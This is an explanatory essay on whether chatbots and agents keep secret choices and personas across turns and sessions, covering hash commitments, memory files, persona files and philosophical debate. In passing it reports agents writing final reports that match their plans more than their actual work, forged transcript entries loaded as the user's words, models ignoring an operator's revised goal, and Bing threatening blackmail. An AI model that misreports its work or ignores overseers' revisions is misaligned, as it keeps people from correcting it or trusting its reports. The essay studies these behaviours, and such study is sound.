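Regenerating the reveal leaves the opening turn unchanged, so if the chatbot's note is kept, it should name the same object each time. Regenerating the opening turn discards the note along with the reply, and the model chooses again. A useful test does both. The player tells the chatbot to think of an object and reply only "Ready", so that its wording cannot hint at the object. The player then asks for the object and regenerates the answer to collect five reveals. Repeating this with regenerated openings gives five openings with five reveals each.

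If the chatbot keeps a note of its choice, the 25 reveals might be five elephants, five kettles, five violins, five elephants and five ladders, with each group of five coming from one opening. Without a note, the objects would vary within an opening too. If all 25 are elephants, the player has learned only that the model tends to pick elephants.

That last result is quite likely in practice. When Baldelli and colleagues listed the words their models revealed in Hangman, Qwen3-32B leaned towards "elephant". Suppose a model that has stored nothing names an elephant 90 per cent of the time. The probability of ten identical reveals is then

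0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so about one player in three would see a perfect record from a chatbot with no choice to keep. The player would need 29 identical reveals before the chance of such a coincidence fell below 5 per cent. At a preference of 99 per cent, the number rises to 299.

The questions can also make one object the favourite. Once the answers have established that the object is alive, grey and heavier than a car, and has a trunk, any chatbot will name an elephant. The player should therefore ask for the reveal early, while many objects still fit.

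A better remedy is to ask for something with no favourite answer, such as an object together with a colour and a four-digit number. If a chatbot with nothing stored gives no single combination more than 5 per cent of the time, the probability of two identical reveals is at most 5 per cent, and of three at most 0.25 per cent. Three regenerations would then give the player more evidence than ten did with the elephant, but they would show only that the model can repeat a name. To learn whether the record also affects ordinary answers, the player could replace the reveal with a question such as "Is it alive?" and check whether the replies stay the same within each opening and vary between openings.

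### Publishing a hash

Regeneration can suggest that a choice existed, but a hash, which Gemini offered to print in its Hangman game, can prove it. The same text always gives the same hash, and for a good hash function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one. Cryptographers call the general method a commitment scheme, or commit-and-reveal. For twenty questions it could work like this:

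1. The chatbot chooses "elephant" and calls a code tool, which generates a random string of 32 hexadecimal digits called a salt.
2. The tool computes h = SHA-256(salt ‖ "elephant"), where ‖ means that one text follows directly after the other.
3. The chatbot saves the salt and the object in its private notes and prints h in its first reply.
4. The player asks the questions, and the chatbot answers them.
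5. At the end, the chatbot discloses the salt and the object. The player computes the hash independently and compares it with h.
6. The player checks every answer against an elephant.

The chatbot needs the tool because a language model that writes a hash as ordinary text is predicting likely digits and will almost certainly get it wrong. The player would then accuse an honest chatbot of cheating.

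Gemini's proposal had no salt, so a player could find the secret by hashing every word in a dictionary until one gave the printed code. An ordinary computer can hash 100,000 nouns in well under a second. A salt of 32 hexadecimal digits has 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible values, and the player would have to try each noun with each of them. The tool should generate the salt, because a model may pick some strings more often than others, as it does with animals. The salt's length also has to be fixed in advance. If the salt came after the object and could be any text, the chatbot could reveal "car" with a salt beginning "pet", or "carpet" with the rest of the same salt, and both would match the hash.

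The chatbot must still keep the object in its private notes, and now the salt too, until the end of the game. If it loses the salt, it can still name the elephant but cannot prove that the elephant was its choice. If it loses only the object, it could recover it by hashing the salt with every word in a dictionary. If it loses both, it can only improvise, and the player will find out when nothing it discloses matches h. The player's interface must also hide the tool call, or the code will show the word "elephant" before the game begins.

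A matching hash proves that the chatbot fixed the object before the first question and did not replace it, but it does not prove that the chatbot answered honestly. The chatbot could say that the object lives in the sea and then reveal that it was an elephant, with a valid salt. The player has to catch this by checking the answers against the object, which is easy for a question like "Does it live in the sea?" and harder for one like "Is it fairly common?"

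### Encoded records, summaries and logs

Shanahan and colleagues proposed recording the object in code, for example as "ryrcunag" for "elephant". This fixes the object as firmly as a hash does. Unlike a hash, it needs no private notes, but any player who recognises the cipher can read it. The code may be enough for a friendly game. It also lets anyone whose program sends the conversation history run the swap test by replacing "ryrcunag" with "grncbg" ("teapot") and checking whether the answers change to fit a teapot.

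Reasoning summaries let a player look for the choice directly, but opening them before the end spoils the game. They are also better at showing that a model lost its choice than at confirming that it kept one. Gemini's summaries showed it switching from "GALAXY" to "JUNGLE". After the challenge, another summary listed "SYSTEM", "NUMBER" and "EXPERT" as words that would fit, and Gemini offered to "lock in" a word "mentally" if the player wanted to continue. If "GALAXY" had appeared in every summary, the model might have kept it or might have picked the same favourite again each time. A summary may also leave out the word, and players cannot check it against the original because, as Quanta Magazine reports, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw reasoning.

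Asking the chatbot whether it used its record is even less reliable. When a planted sentence made a model leave out Einstein, Hao and colleagues asked why he was missing. With the extreme reason, the models acknowledged the planted sentence in 1 to 18 per cent of cases, and otherwise gave explanations such as wanting a diversity of fields. With the mild reason, they acknowledged it in 14 to 71 per cent of cases.

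A developer with complete logs can see the note and confirm that the program sent it to the model at every turn, which settles the first two conditions for a commitment. This doesn't show whether the answers depended on the note. *When Chains of Thought Don’t Matter* (2026) similarly distinguishes examining a model's reasoning for suspicious text from testing whether the answer depends on that reasoning. If the logs contain the full context of each turn, the developer can test this dependence by restoring a past game, replacing the elephant in the note with a teapot, and asking the player's questions again.

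## What changes when the choice is stored across sessions?

A developer with complete logs can restore a past game, but an agent (a program in which a language model uses tools to work through a task) often has to continue without them. A new session starts with none of the old context. According to *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026), the agent then has access only to what its memory system wrote and what that system retrieves for the current request. The agent can use a recorded choice only if it is in that material.

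### A game over two days

Suppose a player starts twenty questions on Monday, asks eight questions and stops for the night. The agent chose an elephant before the first question, wrote it to a state file and updated the file after every answer. On Monday evening the file contains:

| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Secret object | Elephant. Keep until the game ends |
| Answers so far | Alive: yes. Fits in a shoebox: no. Lives in the sea: no. Dangerous: yes. (Four more follow) |
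| Questions left | 12 |

On Tuesday, the program starts a new session with a newer model, which has read none of Monday's conversation. The model reads the system prompt, the file and the ninth question, "Does it eat meat?", and answers "No".

The file needs to include Monday's answers as well as the object, because the program no longer sends Monday's messages to the model. On Tuesday the player can scroll up and read those answers, but the model can't see them unless they are in the file. Without a file, the model might agree in the new session that the object fits in a shoebox. If the file named only the elephant, the newer model could still contradict Monday's vaguer answers, for example by denying that elephants are dangerous.

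### Where the object can be stored

The simplest solution is to keep the whole conversation. OpenAI lets programs create a conversation object with a permanent identifier, which stores messages, tool calls and their results. A program can return to it from another device or in a later job, and it isn't subject to the 30-day limit on ordinary stored responses. Returning to it continues Monday's session rather than starting a new one. This helps only if the agent wrote "elephant" in something the model will read again, and the conversation can't grow beyond the model's context limit.

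With a memory tool, the model chooses what to keep. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a design in which Claude asks the developer's program to view, create, edit, rename or delete files in a directory, and the program does this on storage the developer controls. The API adds instructions to the system prompt for Claude to check the directory before doing anything else, record its progress and assume that its context might be reset at any moment. On Tuesday, Claude would list the directory and open the game file, and the program would return the file's text as a tool result.

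For software projects that last several sessions, Anthropic recommends using the first session only to set up the files, including a log of what is done and what comes next. In each later session, the agent reads the log at the start and updates it at the end. An agent following this approach in the guessing game would record the elephant before accepting any questions.

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also have memory features in their apps that bring selected information from earlier chats into new ones. The provider's software saves and loads this information, and users can usually review and delete it. If the software uses only the visible conversation, as the retrieval memories in Hangman did, it can't save the secret choice of an elephant. A player who looks through the list of memories will see the answer if the software does save it.

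Coding agents, which edit and run software in a developer's folders, commonly store information in ordinary files. *Architectural Design Decisions in AI Agent Harnesses* (2026) examined the software built around agents and found storage ranging from none to databases. Files were the main way of managing context in 16 projects (22.9 per cent).

Some of these files load automatically. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) tested Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. In all three, text that the agent wrote to a project's memory file appeared in the model's input at the next session. Each user also has a file that loads in every project, so a choice saved there would appear even when the agent was working on an unrelated project.

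The agent has to open other files itself. *ESAA-Conversational* (2026) describes a system in which different coding agents share one set of records. A new agent first reads short files on the current state, decisions, tasks and handover, and opens the full log only when it needs more detail.

### Getting the object into the file

An agent may say it will remember the object and then save nothing. *Empty Commitments* (2026) checks whether an agent that makes a promise also calls a tool that would let it keep the promise. The test does not compare the call's contents with the promise, so an agent that promised to remember an elephant and saved "teapot" would pass.

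The instructions can also discourage saving the choice. Under the default instruction file reproduced in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), agents should record decisions and context but "Skip the secrets unless asked to keep them." The line is probably about private information, but an agent could easily apply it to a secret object.

Long tasks make omissions more likely. In a pilot experiment in *The Agent Board* (2026), an agent moved 10, 50 or 200 database tables one at a time. Partway through, it discovered a setting that it had to keep using. It then started a job lasting hours and ended its turn. To resume, it had to give the job's identifier, the number of tables moved, the next table and the setting. When the researchers asked only for a note to a reader who had not seen the conversation, the agent resumed correctly in 20 of 20 runs with 10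 tables, 15 of 20 with 50 and 1 of 20 with 200.

The scores make these failures look broader than they were. In 17 of the 19 failures with 200 tables, the note recorded the correct setting and lacked only the number of tables moved. Every later step depended on that setting, much as every later answer depends on the elephant. An agent that took notes this way might well remember the object but lose count of the questions.

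Each time the agent rewrites its notes, it can lose something that an earlier version contained. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) follows notes along a chain of agents trying to work out the rules of test worlds. With GPT-6.1 Sol, a fact that was correct in one note was correct in the next 89 per cent of the time. If the entry for the secret object had the same chance at each rewriting, the probability of its surviving five rewritings would be

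0.89⁵ ≈ 0.56.

A single noun is easier to copy than a rule, so the real figure for the elephant should be higher. But a lost noun is harder to recover than a lost rule. When a fact was missing from one of GPT-6.1 Sol's notes, it appeared in the next note 14 per cent of the time, and an agent can sometimes work out a rule again from experience. Tuesday's model would have only the answers already given to lead it back to the elephant.

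A summary can also weaken an entry without removing it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested whether a restriction survives when one agent hands work to another. It survived in all 120 cases when the second agent received it directly, but in only 65.8 per cent when the handover put a deadline ahead of it, and in the same share when the summary left an unresolved approval to the next agent. The researchers chose these rewordings to strain the restriction, so ordinary summaries may do less damage. In the game, "Elephant. Keep until the game ends" might become "Object: probably a large animal", which would let Tuesday's model choose a hippopotamus instead.

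Keeping the file separate from the summary reduces this risk. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a test of compaction, found that progress saved outside the context makes up for part of what a summary loses. The agent still has to read the file after compaction and avoid rewriting it from the summary.

### Getting the file into the next session

Under the default instructions in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, an agent starts each session by reading its notes for that day and the day before. It reads its long-term memory file only in a direct chat with its owner. If an agent recorded its choice of an elephant in Monday's daily notes, it would load that choice on Tuesday. On Wednesday, it would load the choice only if it had copied it to the long-term file and was in a direct chat with its owner.

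Claude needs the same memory directory it used on Monday. The developer's program decides where that directory is, so moving the game to a different server could leave Claude with an empty one. The tool's viewing command also cuts off text files above 16,000 characters unless Claude asks for the rest, so the object is safer near the top of the file.

Even if the file loads, the new session may contain an instruction that conflicts with it. The operator might have changed the system prompt to "Start a new game every day", or the player might ask for something smaller. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested conflicting instructions in a simulated investment fund. The system prompt told the model to maximise profit, and the next user message told it to minimise carbon emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in all ten runs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash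 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently followed the user.

Whether the chatbot sticks with the elephant may therefore depend on the model and on where the program puts the file. The results do not show what would happen with a memory tool, because its text arrives as a tool result, not as a system prompt or user message.

Models can also hold on to a goal for too long. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. A model that behaved like Qwen in the guessing game might keep the elephant after the operator had properly ended the game. This would pass a simple test of consistency, but ignoring the operator's revision is different from honouring a choice.

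Storing an instruction in a file also doesn't guarantee that an agent will follow it. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compared the instructions in coding agents' context files with 6,541 code changes that the agents made in 268 public projects. Average compliance was 59.8 per cent for the 2,053 instructions that the researchers could check. Agents followed some instructions every time and others never, so the average is a poor predictor of compliance with any particular instruction. Answering questions about an elephant named in a file may be easier than following these instructions, which concerned coding conventions and similar matters.

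### Changes between Monday and Tuesday

Another session can overwrite the file in the meantime. According to the description Claude receives, the memory tool's "create" command can replace an existing file, but Anthropic's reference version returns an error instead. Anthropic lets developers decide which behavior to use. If the program allowed replacement, a second game that used the same filename would erase the stored elephant.

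Deleting old files can have the same effect. Anthropic suggests adding a prompt that lets agents with cluttered directories delete files that are no longer relevant, and it advises developers to remove files that have gone unused for a long time. A player who returned after six months might find that the agent had no record of the game.

Agents can also leave too much in their notes. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) examines agents' notes from unfamiliar interactive games. In one game, the agent recorded a two-cell model of the player, "corrected" it to a one-cell model, and returned to the two-cell model eighty actions later. The first model and the mistaken correction remained in the notes, 65 lines apart, with neither marked as withdrawn. If Monday's agent had considered a giraffe before settling on an elephant, Tuesday's might find both names in the notes.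 Keeping a single entry for the current object, and replacing it when the choice changes, would avoid this.

A player or another program can deliberately alter the stored record. When the coding tools in *Ring-0 by Default* resumed a session, they loaded correctly formatted forged entries from the saved transcript as though the user had written them. None of the tools checked whether the history was genuine. By contrast, Anthropic's API rejects signed reasoning blocks that have been tampered with.

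A false entry can also come from ordinary conversation. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026), a user makes a claim that the agent may save to its notes. The researchers then wipe the chat history and ask related questions in a new chat, so any influence of the claim must come from what the agent saved. In the guessing game, a player's joke on Monday that the object was a hippopotamus could be in the file on Tuesday. The experiment tests whether an agent relies on a user's claim, but not whether a false claim can replace the agent's own choice.

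### A newer model, several copies and human readers

A plain file has an advantage over hidden reasoning because a different model can read it. Anthropic drops reasoning blocks that a new model cannot read, but any Claude model from the Claude 4 generation onwards can use the memory tool. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) illustrates the benefit for practical decisions with a worked example, but does not test it. On the first day, an engineer and an agent decide how a service should recognise repeated requests and record the decision with its reasons. Other sessions, tools and agents later work from the same record.

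A new model may also inherit mistakes. In the investment experiment, the newer models kept to the profit goal almost perfectly over 30 steps when they worked alone. Menon and colleagues then had them take over from the older GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted towards low-emission companies. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to the assigned goal. In a second simulation, where models decided the order of patients in an emergency department, most of the models recovered from the inherited drift.

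The models in this experiment read the whole history of their predecessor's actions, whereas Tuesday's model reads only a file. But the file could contain the same kind of mistake. If Monday's model had wrongly recorded that its object lives in the sea, Tuesday's model would have to choose between keeping the elephant as its object and staying consistent with the recorded answer.

Several copies of an agent can also use the record at once. Suppose the player opens the game on a phone and a laptop on Tuesday, and each device starts its own session. Both copies read that 12 questions remain. One answers a question about meat, the other answers one about trunks, and each saves "11". If each rewrites the whole file, the second save erases the first answer and the player gets an extra question.

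The player has also accidentally run a fork test by continuing the game on both a phone and a laptop. If the memory file names the elephant, both copies of the chatbot can answer from it. If the file contains only Monday's answers, the copy on the phone may end up with a hippopotamus and the copy on the laptop with a bear.

Anthropic's command for replacing text gives some protection against lost updates because it works only if the exact text is still in the file. Once the first copy had changed "Questions left: 12" to "Questions left: 11", the second copy could not make the same change and would have to read the file again. *Ring-0 by Default* found that only one of the three coding tools checked for simultaneous updates, though models usually avoided the problem by rereading the file before changing it.

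People can read and correct a state file, which is useful when an agent has recorded a decision wrongly. But in a guessing game, if the file is on the player's own computer, the player can look up the elephant or change it to a hippopotamus, and the next session would have no sign that someone else made the change. The agent could then answer every question consistently about an object it never chose. Correction may also be incomplete. In the coding tools, deleting a memory file left its text in saved transcripts, so a resumed session could bring the deleted entry back.

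### Whose choice do the experiments test?

In most research on whether agents keep to a goal, the researchers assign the goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, introduced the investment simulation that Menon and colleagues later used. They put a goal in the system prompt and exposed four models to emails and news articles that favoured the opposite goal. With a brief instruction to maximise profit, the share of the budget that went to suitable companies was 51 to 93 percentage points lower than in runs without this pressure. A more forceful instruction reduced the drift. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra software support, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

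The newer models in the 2026 study resisted the same kind of pressure much better when they worked alone. Neither study shows whether the models would stick equally well to a goal they had chosen themselves. The system prompt also stayed in context throughout, so the agents never had to save the goal or recover it in a new session.

Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, studied how closely agents followed a plan in 21,120 runs of fixing software, using four models and eight versions of the instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, reproduce the bug, repair it and check the repair. Agents followed it to varying degrees, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations and increased successful repairs. This suggests that an agent with a state file should reread it during a long session, not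 only at the start, although the researchers, not the agents, supplied the plan in these runs.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied plans that agents had stated themselves. In 2,646 coding sessions with real developers, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 per cent of their planned steps. The researchers sorted plans and actions into six types, such as reading, writing and running commands, so an agent that planned to edit one file and edited another instead would appear to have kept its plan. A language model extracted the planned steps, and a hand check found that 33 of 171 extracted steps were not in the agent's text.

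Departing from a plan may also have been the right decision. Developers were no more likely to change the agent's code afterwards when the agent had departed further from its plan. The study can't show whether the agent revised its plan deliberately or forgot a step, which is what matters for commitment.

It does contain a warning about progress files. The more an agent's work departed from its plan, the more its final report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work. On average, a report mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. These reports were for developers, and agents might write differently for a later session, but a state file should be built from the action log wherever possible.

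Storytelling comes closer to a secret object, because a narrator invents facts and must then respect them. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as narrators of interactive versions of 100 films, with a player that tried to push the story off course. An automatic checker kept a list of facts, including those the narrator added, and stopped a run at the first conflict. GPT-5.2 did best, but only 42 per cent of its stories were still running after 20 turns. Not all the failures were contradictions of the narrator's own inventions, because a story could also end when the narrator ignored the player or broke a rule of the plot. Contradictions of established facts ended 40 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model.

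A more elaborate memory system did not remove this problem. With GPT-4o-mini, it reduced conflicts with the plot from 26 to 4 per cent of runs but barely changed factual contradictions, which occurred in 59 per cent of runs compared with 60. All of these results come from single sessions.

Studies that span several sessions mostly test whether agents can use information received or discovered earlier. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, simulated a week in which an agent had to remember to carry out a user's requests at the right time while doing other work. The best of their eight models, GPT-5.4, scored 65.1 per cent on F1, which penalises both missed tasks and tasks carried out when they were not due. *MemoryArena* (2026) uses tasks that depend on information from earlier sessions, and *Momento* (2026) makes earlier conversations relevant to later decisions. *NeuroState-Bench* (2026)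 tests commitments, but they are defined by the benchmark rather than by the agent.

The studies differ in who supplied the thing to be kept and in whether the agent had to carry it past a break:

| Study | What the agent had to keep | Break in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Arike and colleagues | Goal from the system prompt | None |
| Menon and colleagues | Goal from the system prompt | In some runs, a new model took over with the full history |
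| Liu and colleagues | Plan from the system prompt | None |
| Liu and Gabriel | User's requests | Simulated week |
| *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* | User's claim, if saved | New chat with the history wiped |
| *The Agent Board* | Facts found during the task | Resumed from the agent's own note |
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Agent's own plan | None |
| Ma and colleagues | Plot rules and facts, some invented by the narrator | None |

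None of these experiments has an agent make a free choice in one session and then tests whether its answers in another session depend on that choice. The two-day game could test this. After Monday's session, a researcher would run the swap test on the file, using a hippopotamus as the replacement because it also fits Monday's answers. On Tuesday, the agent would answer "Does it have a trunk?" in new sessions, some with the original file and some with the altered one. Repeating the test with a newer model would show whether the choice survived the change of model.

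## Can a note fix a character as well as an object?

The file that carried the elephant from Monday to Tuesday could also carry a description of the agent. A persona file does this. The program loads it at the start of each session, usually as part of the system prompt, so every session begins with the same account of who is speaking. A developer may write all of it, or the agent may add to it as it works. For an invented assistant called Mira, it might contain:

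| Entry | Contents |
|---|---|
| Name | Mira |
| Manner | Blunt. Does not flatter |
| Money | Cautious. Advises against borrowing |
| Last session | User found me condescending. Apologise if it happens again |

In the 2023 paper, the secret object was only an analogy for the chatbot's character. A hidden note lets the chatbot commit to one object, an exception noted in the footnote. If the analogy holds fully, a persona file should also let it commit to one character, and Mira would be one settled persona instead of a range of possible ones.

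One difficulty is that the chatbots of 2023 already had a hidden passage describing the part they should play, and Shanahan and colleagues still conclude that such a chatbot keeps many characters open. They call the description "necessarily brief" and expect the conversation to extend or overwrite it, so a user can lead the chatbot into a very different part. Their example is Microsoft's Bing search engine, which in February 2023 threatened a user with blackmail and professed love, although companies try to give their chatbots friendly and polite personas.

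A longer description would narrow the range from the start, but Shanahan and colleagues could say a range would remain. The more important difference is that an agent can write in its persona file. Nobody could have written the entry about Mira's condescension before the session where it happened. The entry preserves something a conversation established, just as the note in Hangman preserves a word.

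### Who writes the note and who reads it

The case against the repair starts from a phrase in the 2023 paper, "role-play all the way down". Shanahan and colleagues mean that there is no true voice of the model behind the characters. Only the characters appear to have beliefs and goals, and the model and its sampling program have none of their own. Hidden reasoning is more text sampled from the same model. If Mira's reasoning contains "I should be blunt", her character was not yet fixed when that sentence was sampled, and a regenerated opening might have produced "I should be gentle". The note would then be part of the role-play too.

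Put this way, the objection would also rule out the choice of the elephant, since no settled player chose that noun either. The program drew it at random, and the game worked because later answers could depend on it. A choice can therefore stay fixed even if no settled player made it.

The objection is stronger when it concerns what the note can make true. Writing "elephant" makes the elephant the secret object, because nothing else in the game could show that the object was really a teapot. The same goes for the name Mira. But writing "I am honest" does not make the writer honest, because a dishonest character would write it too.

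Shanahan and colleagues describe a way to test this, using an imagined chatbot that a malicious seller has told to mislead car buyers. Buyer A knows the car's mileage but not its age, and buyer B knows its age but not its mileage. To deceive both, the chatbot has to lie to A about the age and to B about the mileage. One person can play both buyers in separate conversations and compare the answers. This is close to a fork test, but it examines a trait, whereas the Hangman test examined a word. If the seller's file contained "honest", the comparison would show whether that entry affected what the chatbot told the buyers.

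A character note also depends heavily on its reader. Birch, a philosopher, argues that no lasting character exists in a chat, because copies of a model in different data centres may handle successive turns, with only the text to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026), who disagree with him, report in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that he compares this to a doctor handing a patient over to a successor, who can read the clinical notes without becoming the first doctor. The comparison seems to fit a persona file even better, since such a file usually holds far less than a full conversation.

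Keeling and Street reply that the two doctors have different memories and dispositions, whereas two running copies of the same model do not. If the second doctor were an exact duplicate of the first, the handover would not break the continuity. This is a good reply as long as the model stays the same. But when a developer replaces the model and keeps Mira's file, the new model is not a duplicate of the old one. Keeling and Street leave open whether a sufficiently similar model would preserve the continuity.

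*Position* (2025), a paper against treating language-model agents as normal agents, makes a broader objection. It argues that they remain stateless and stochastic even with external memory and tools, and that this undermines their persistence and consistency. The model itself keeps nothing between calls, but Mira consists of a model, a file and a program that combines them, and in Hangman such a combination kept a word that the model alone could not. Randomness is harder to address, because a file can change the odds of each reply, but replies are still sampled at random.

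It is also unclear what "role-play" rules out. Dung and Thormann (2026) describe "a zoo of positions" that treat language models as merely playing roles, and look for a definition that evidence could test. Suppose Mira gives blunt advice in every session for a year. Someone who objects to the file by saying she only plays a blunt character needs to name an observation that would have been different if she were blunt.

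### Shanahan's later statements

Murray Shanahan (2024), in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, says that the chatbots of the time had no self worth preserving because they lacked a body, a personal history and autobiographical memory. He suggests that a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might make it more legitimate to speak of an agent's needs, desires and selfhood. He also expects tools, planning and explicit lists of goals to narrow the gap between playing a character with intentions and having them.

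Yet Shanahan repeats in the same paper that it is role play all the way down. People change as they age and behave differently in different company, but he thinks we can always speak of a "person behind the mask". He denies this of generative agents, which lack even the biological needs that all animals share. He allows that memory could make the role more authentic, but he does not say that it would reduce many possible characters to one.

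His other papers mostly don't address the question. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) ranks systems by how naturally the word "belief" applies to them. The ranking rises with image input, tools and robot bodies, but does not include memory or hidden reasoning. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), Shanahan limits the discussion to chatbots of the kind available in early 2024, and excludes memory, hidden reasoning and tool use in a footnote. He keeps the superposition view for those chatbots, so his conclusion does not cover agents with persona files.

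Shanahan observes that a self belonging to a single conversation is literally a piece of text combined with a computer program. Anyone can edit the text, copy it, merge it with another or continue it with a different model. He thinks these operations would be an affront to a human self. A persona file allows all of them, and the swap test requires editing. A researcher who changes "blunt" to "tactful" in Mira's file learns whether the entry governs her replies, but Mira has no more control over the change than the elephant had. A record can make a character more consistent across sessions, but anyone with access to the file can still change it.

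In May 2026 Shanahan gave the closing talk at a philosophy conference in London. ChainCatcher's *Key Takeaways* (2026) includes a rough translated transcript, in which he still describes a chatbot's role as a superposition that narrows during the dialogue, but says he is now less reluctant to speak of beliefs in today's models. The article's summary adds that persistent memory and long-term activity might give such systems a more stable identity, but this claim is not in the transcript, so Shanahan may not have said it.

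### The character in the conversation

Keeling and Street make a much stronger case that a record can sustain a character. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern. In the Game of Life, a simulation in which the cells of a grid switch on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider appears to travel across the grid. No cell moves, but an observer can predict what will happen with far less effort by tracking the glider than by calculating every cell. On Dennett's view, beliefs and desires are real in this sense when attributing them gives efficient, accurate and robust predictions.

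This standard excludes some characters. In the film *Cast Away*, a man stranded on an island befriends a volleyball he calls Wilson. Wilson's "moods" don't help predict what the ball will do, and a second castaway would have no reason to describe them the same way. Two people playing Dungeons & Dragons can predict each other's moves from the wishes of their characters, a queen and a bard. But the players' own minds explain the game equally well, and they also explain what happens when someone steps out of character, so there is no need to assume that the queen and the bard have minds of their own.

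Keeling and Street argue that a chatbot's character passes where both of these fail. Users can test their predictions against its replies, and there is no player behind it, they argue, because several models may contribute to one conversation. They also cite evidence from Marks and colleagues (2026) that when trained chatbots write outside the format of a dialogue, their output makes little psychological sense. They conclude that the character belongs to the conversation, whose text records it, and is not inside any model.

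In their example of continuity, a user rebukes an assistant for being condescending, and the assistant apologises profusely when it later does it again. The rebuke changes the character's later conduct even if another copy of the model writes the apology. Mira's entry about her last session preserves such a change after the conversation ends. If the entry had left out the rebuke, Tuesday's Mira would have no reason to apologise.

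They also compare the character to the Dread Pirate Roberts in William Goldman's novel *The Princess Bride*, a role that a series of men inherit. The character continues from one man to the next as long as each successor can act the part, and not everyone could. The same condition applies to a persona file, because a new model may read "blunt" and produce a ruder or milder Mira than the old one.

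Keeling and Street offer this as a plausibility case and do not argue that Dennett's theory of mind is true. Even if the theory is true, their case doesn't quite answer the 2023 argument. Suppose two users begin with identical copies of Mira's file, and each asks whether she would lie to protect a friend, which the file doesn't cover. One Mira says yes, the other says no, and each sticks to her answer. Each user could then predict their own Mira well, but they would use different descriptions of her. So each conversation can contain a real pattern even if many characters were possible at the beginning. On this reading, the file determines what the two Miras have in common, and each conversation determines the rest of her character.

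### What a record leaves open

The elephant raises the same problem in a milder form. Suppose the note contains only "dog". A note settles a question if the answer is the same for every object that fits the note. "Dog" settles "Is it alive?", but it doesn't settle "Would it fit under a desk?", because a chihuahua would and a Great Dane would not. If the model answers "yes", it has improvised, even though it had the note before the first question.

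In the game this does little harm. The "yes" joins the transcript, so the record is in effect "a dog that fits under a desk". There are at most twenty questions, so the model has to fill at most twenty gaps, and each one stays filled for as long as the program keeps the answers. With a character, there is no limit on the number of questions. Each answer Mira gives makes her a little more specific, but if nobody copies it into the file, it is gone in the next session and she may give the opposite answer.

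The entries in a character file also leave more undecided than the name of an object does. "Elephant" is enough to establish that the object has a trunk, but "blunt" doesn't establish whether Mira should tell a grieving man that the poem he wrote for his wife's funeral is bad. Entries can conflict, too. The instructions to be blunt and to apologise for condescension might call for different replies to the same complaint, and the file does not rank them.

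A few words can fix far more than they state. "Elephant" implies a habitat, a weight and a diet because the model learned those facts in training. A famous name does the same for a character. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling*, an online essay, discusses a debate in which the philosopher David Chalmers argued that the model Claude "realizes" its assistant character rather than playing it. Jack Lindsey questioned this with a transcript in which the speaker is John F. Kennedy, who says he was born in 1917. A model can complete Kennedy's lines too, and it would be odd to say that it realizes Kennedy. A persona file containing only "John F. Kennedy" would settle thousands of questions about the character, while one containing only "Mira" would settle just her name.

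But a persona that does work, unlike one that only talks, has to fit the environment it works in. A model's Kennedy character cannot telephone his wife or sign a cheque, as Kennedy could, and it knows every common programming language, which doesn't fit what anyone knows of him. An AI assistant that believes it is an AI assistant avoids this problem because it does have users, code tools and memory files. The essay concludes that training in real environments favours accurate self-descriptions, which is plausible but is an argument, not an experimental result. Applied to Mira, it suggests that an entry such as "I grew up in Boston" would be harder to keep up than "I am cautious about money", since Mira's work would sometimes contradict the first but never the second.

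Being accurate leaves much of an assistant's character open. The essay likens the character to a part that an actor has to improvise from half a page of description. An assistant's code runs equally well whether it is playful or solemn, so developers can choose. Once they have trained it to be solemn, it would be solemn in every conversation without needing a note, much as some models name "planet" in most games of Hangman. Shanahan and colleagues set this kind of training aside, but it may be the main reason current chatbots seem to have steadier characters than their argument suggests.

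How steady depends on how strong the leanings are. Suppose Mira's file omits ten yes-or-no traits, and training makes the model lean 90 per cent one way on each, independently of the others. The chance that two sessions agree on one trait is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The chance that they agree on all ten is

0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14.

So about six in seven pairs of sessions would differ on at least one of the ten traits, although each session would look much like the default. If the leanings were 99 per cent, two sessions would agree on all ten about 82 per cent of the time.

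### Testing Mira's file

*Position* recommends measuring agents' identity, persistence and consistency before, during and after deployment. For Mira, a researcher could open many new sessions in three groups: one with the persona file, one with irrelevant text of the same length, and one with the file's "cautious" changed to "relaxed". In each session, the researcher would ask about something the file covers, such as whether to borrow money for a car, and something it doesn't, such as whether to lie for a friend.

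If the advice about the car changed with the entry, the file would determine that trait. If the advice about the friend was nearly always the same, with or without the file, training would have fixed that trait. If the advice about the friend varied within all three groups, neither the file nor training would have fixed the trait, and that part of Mira's character would be made up anew in each session.

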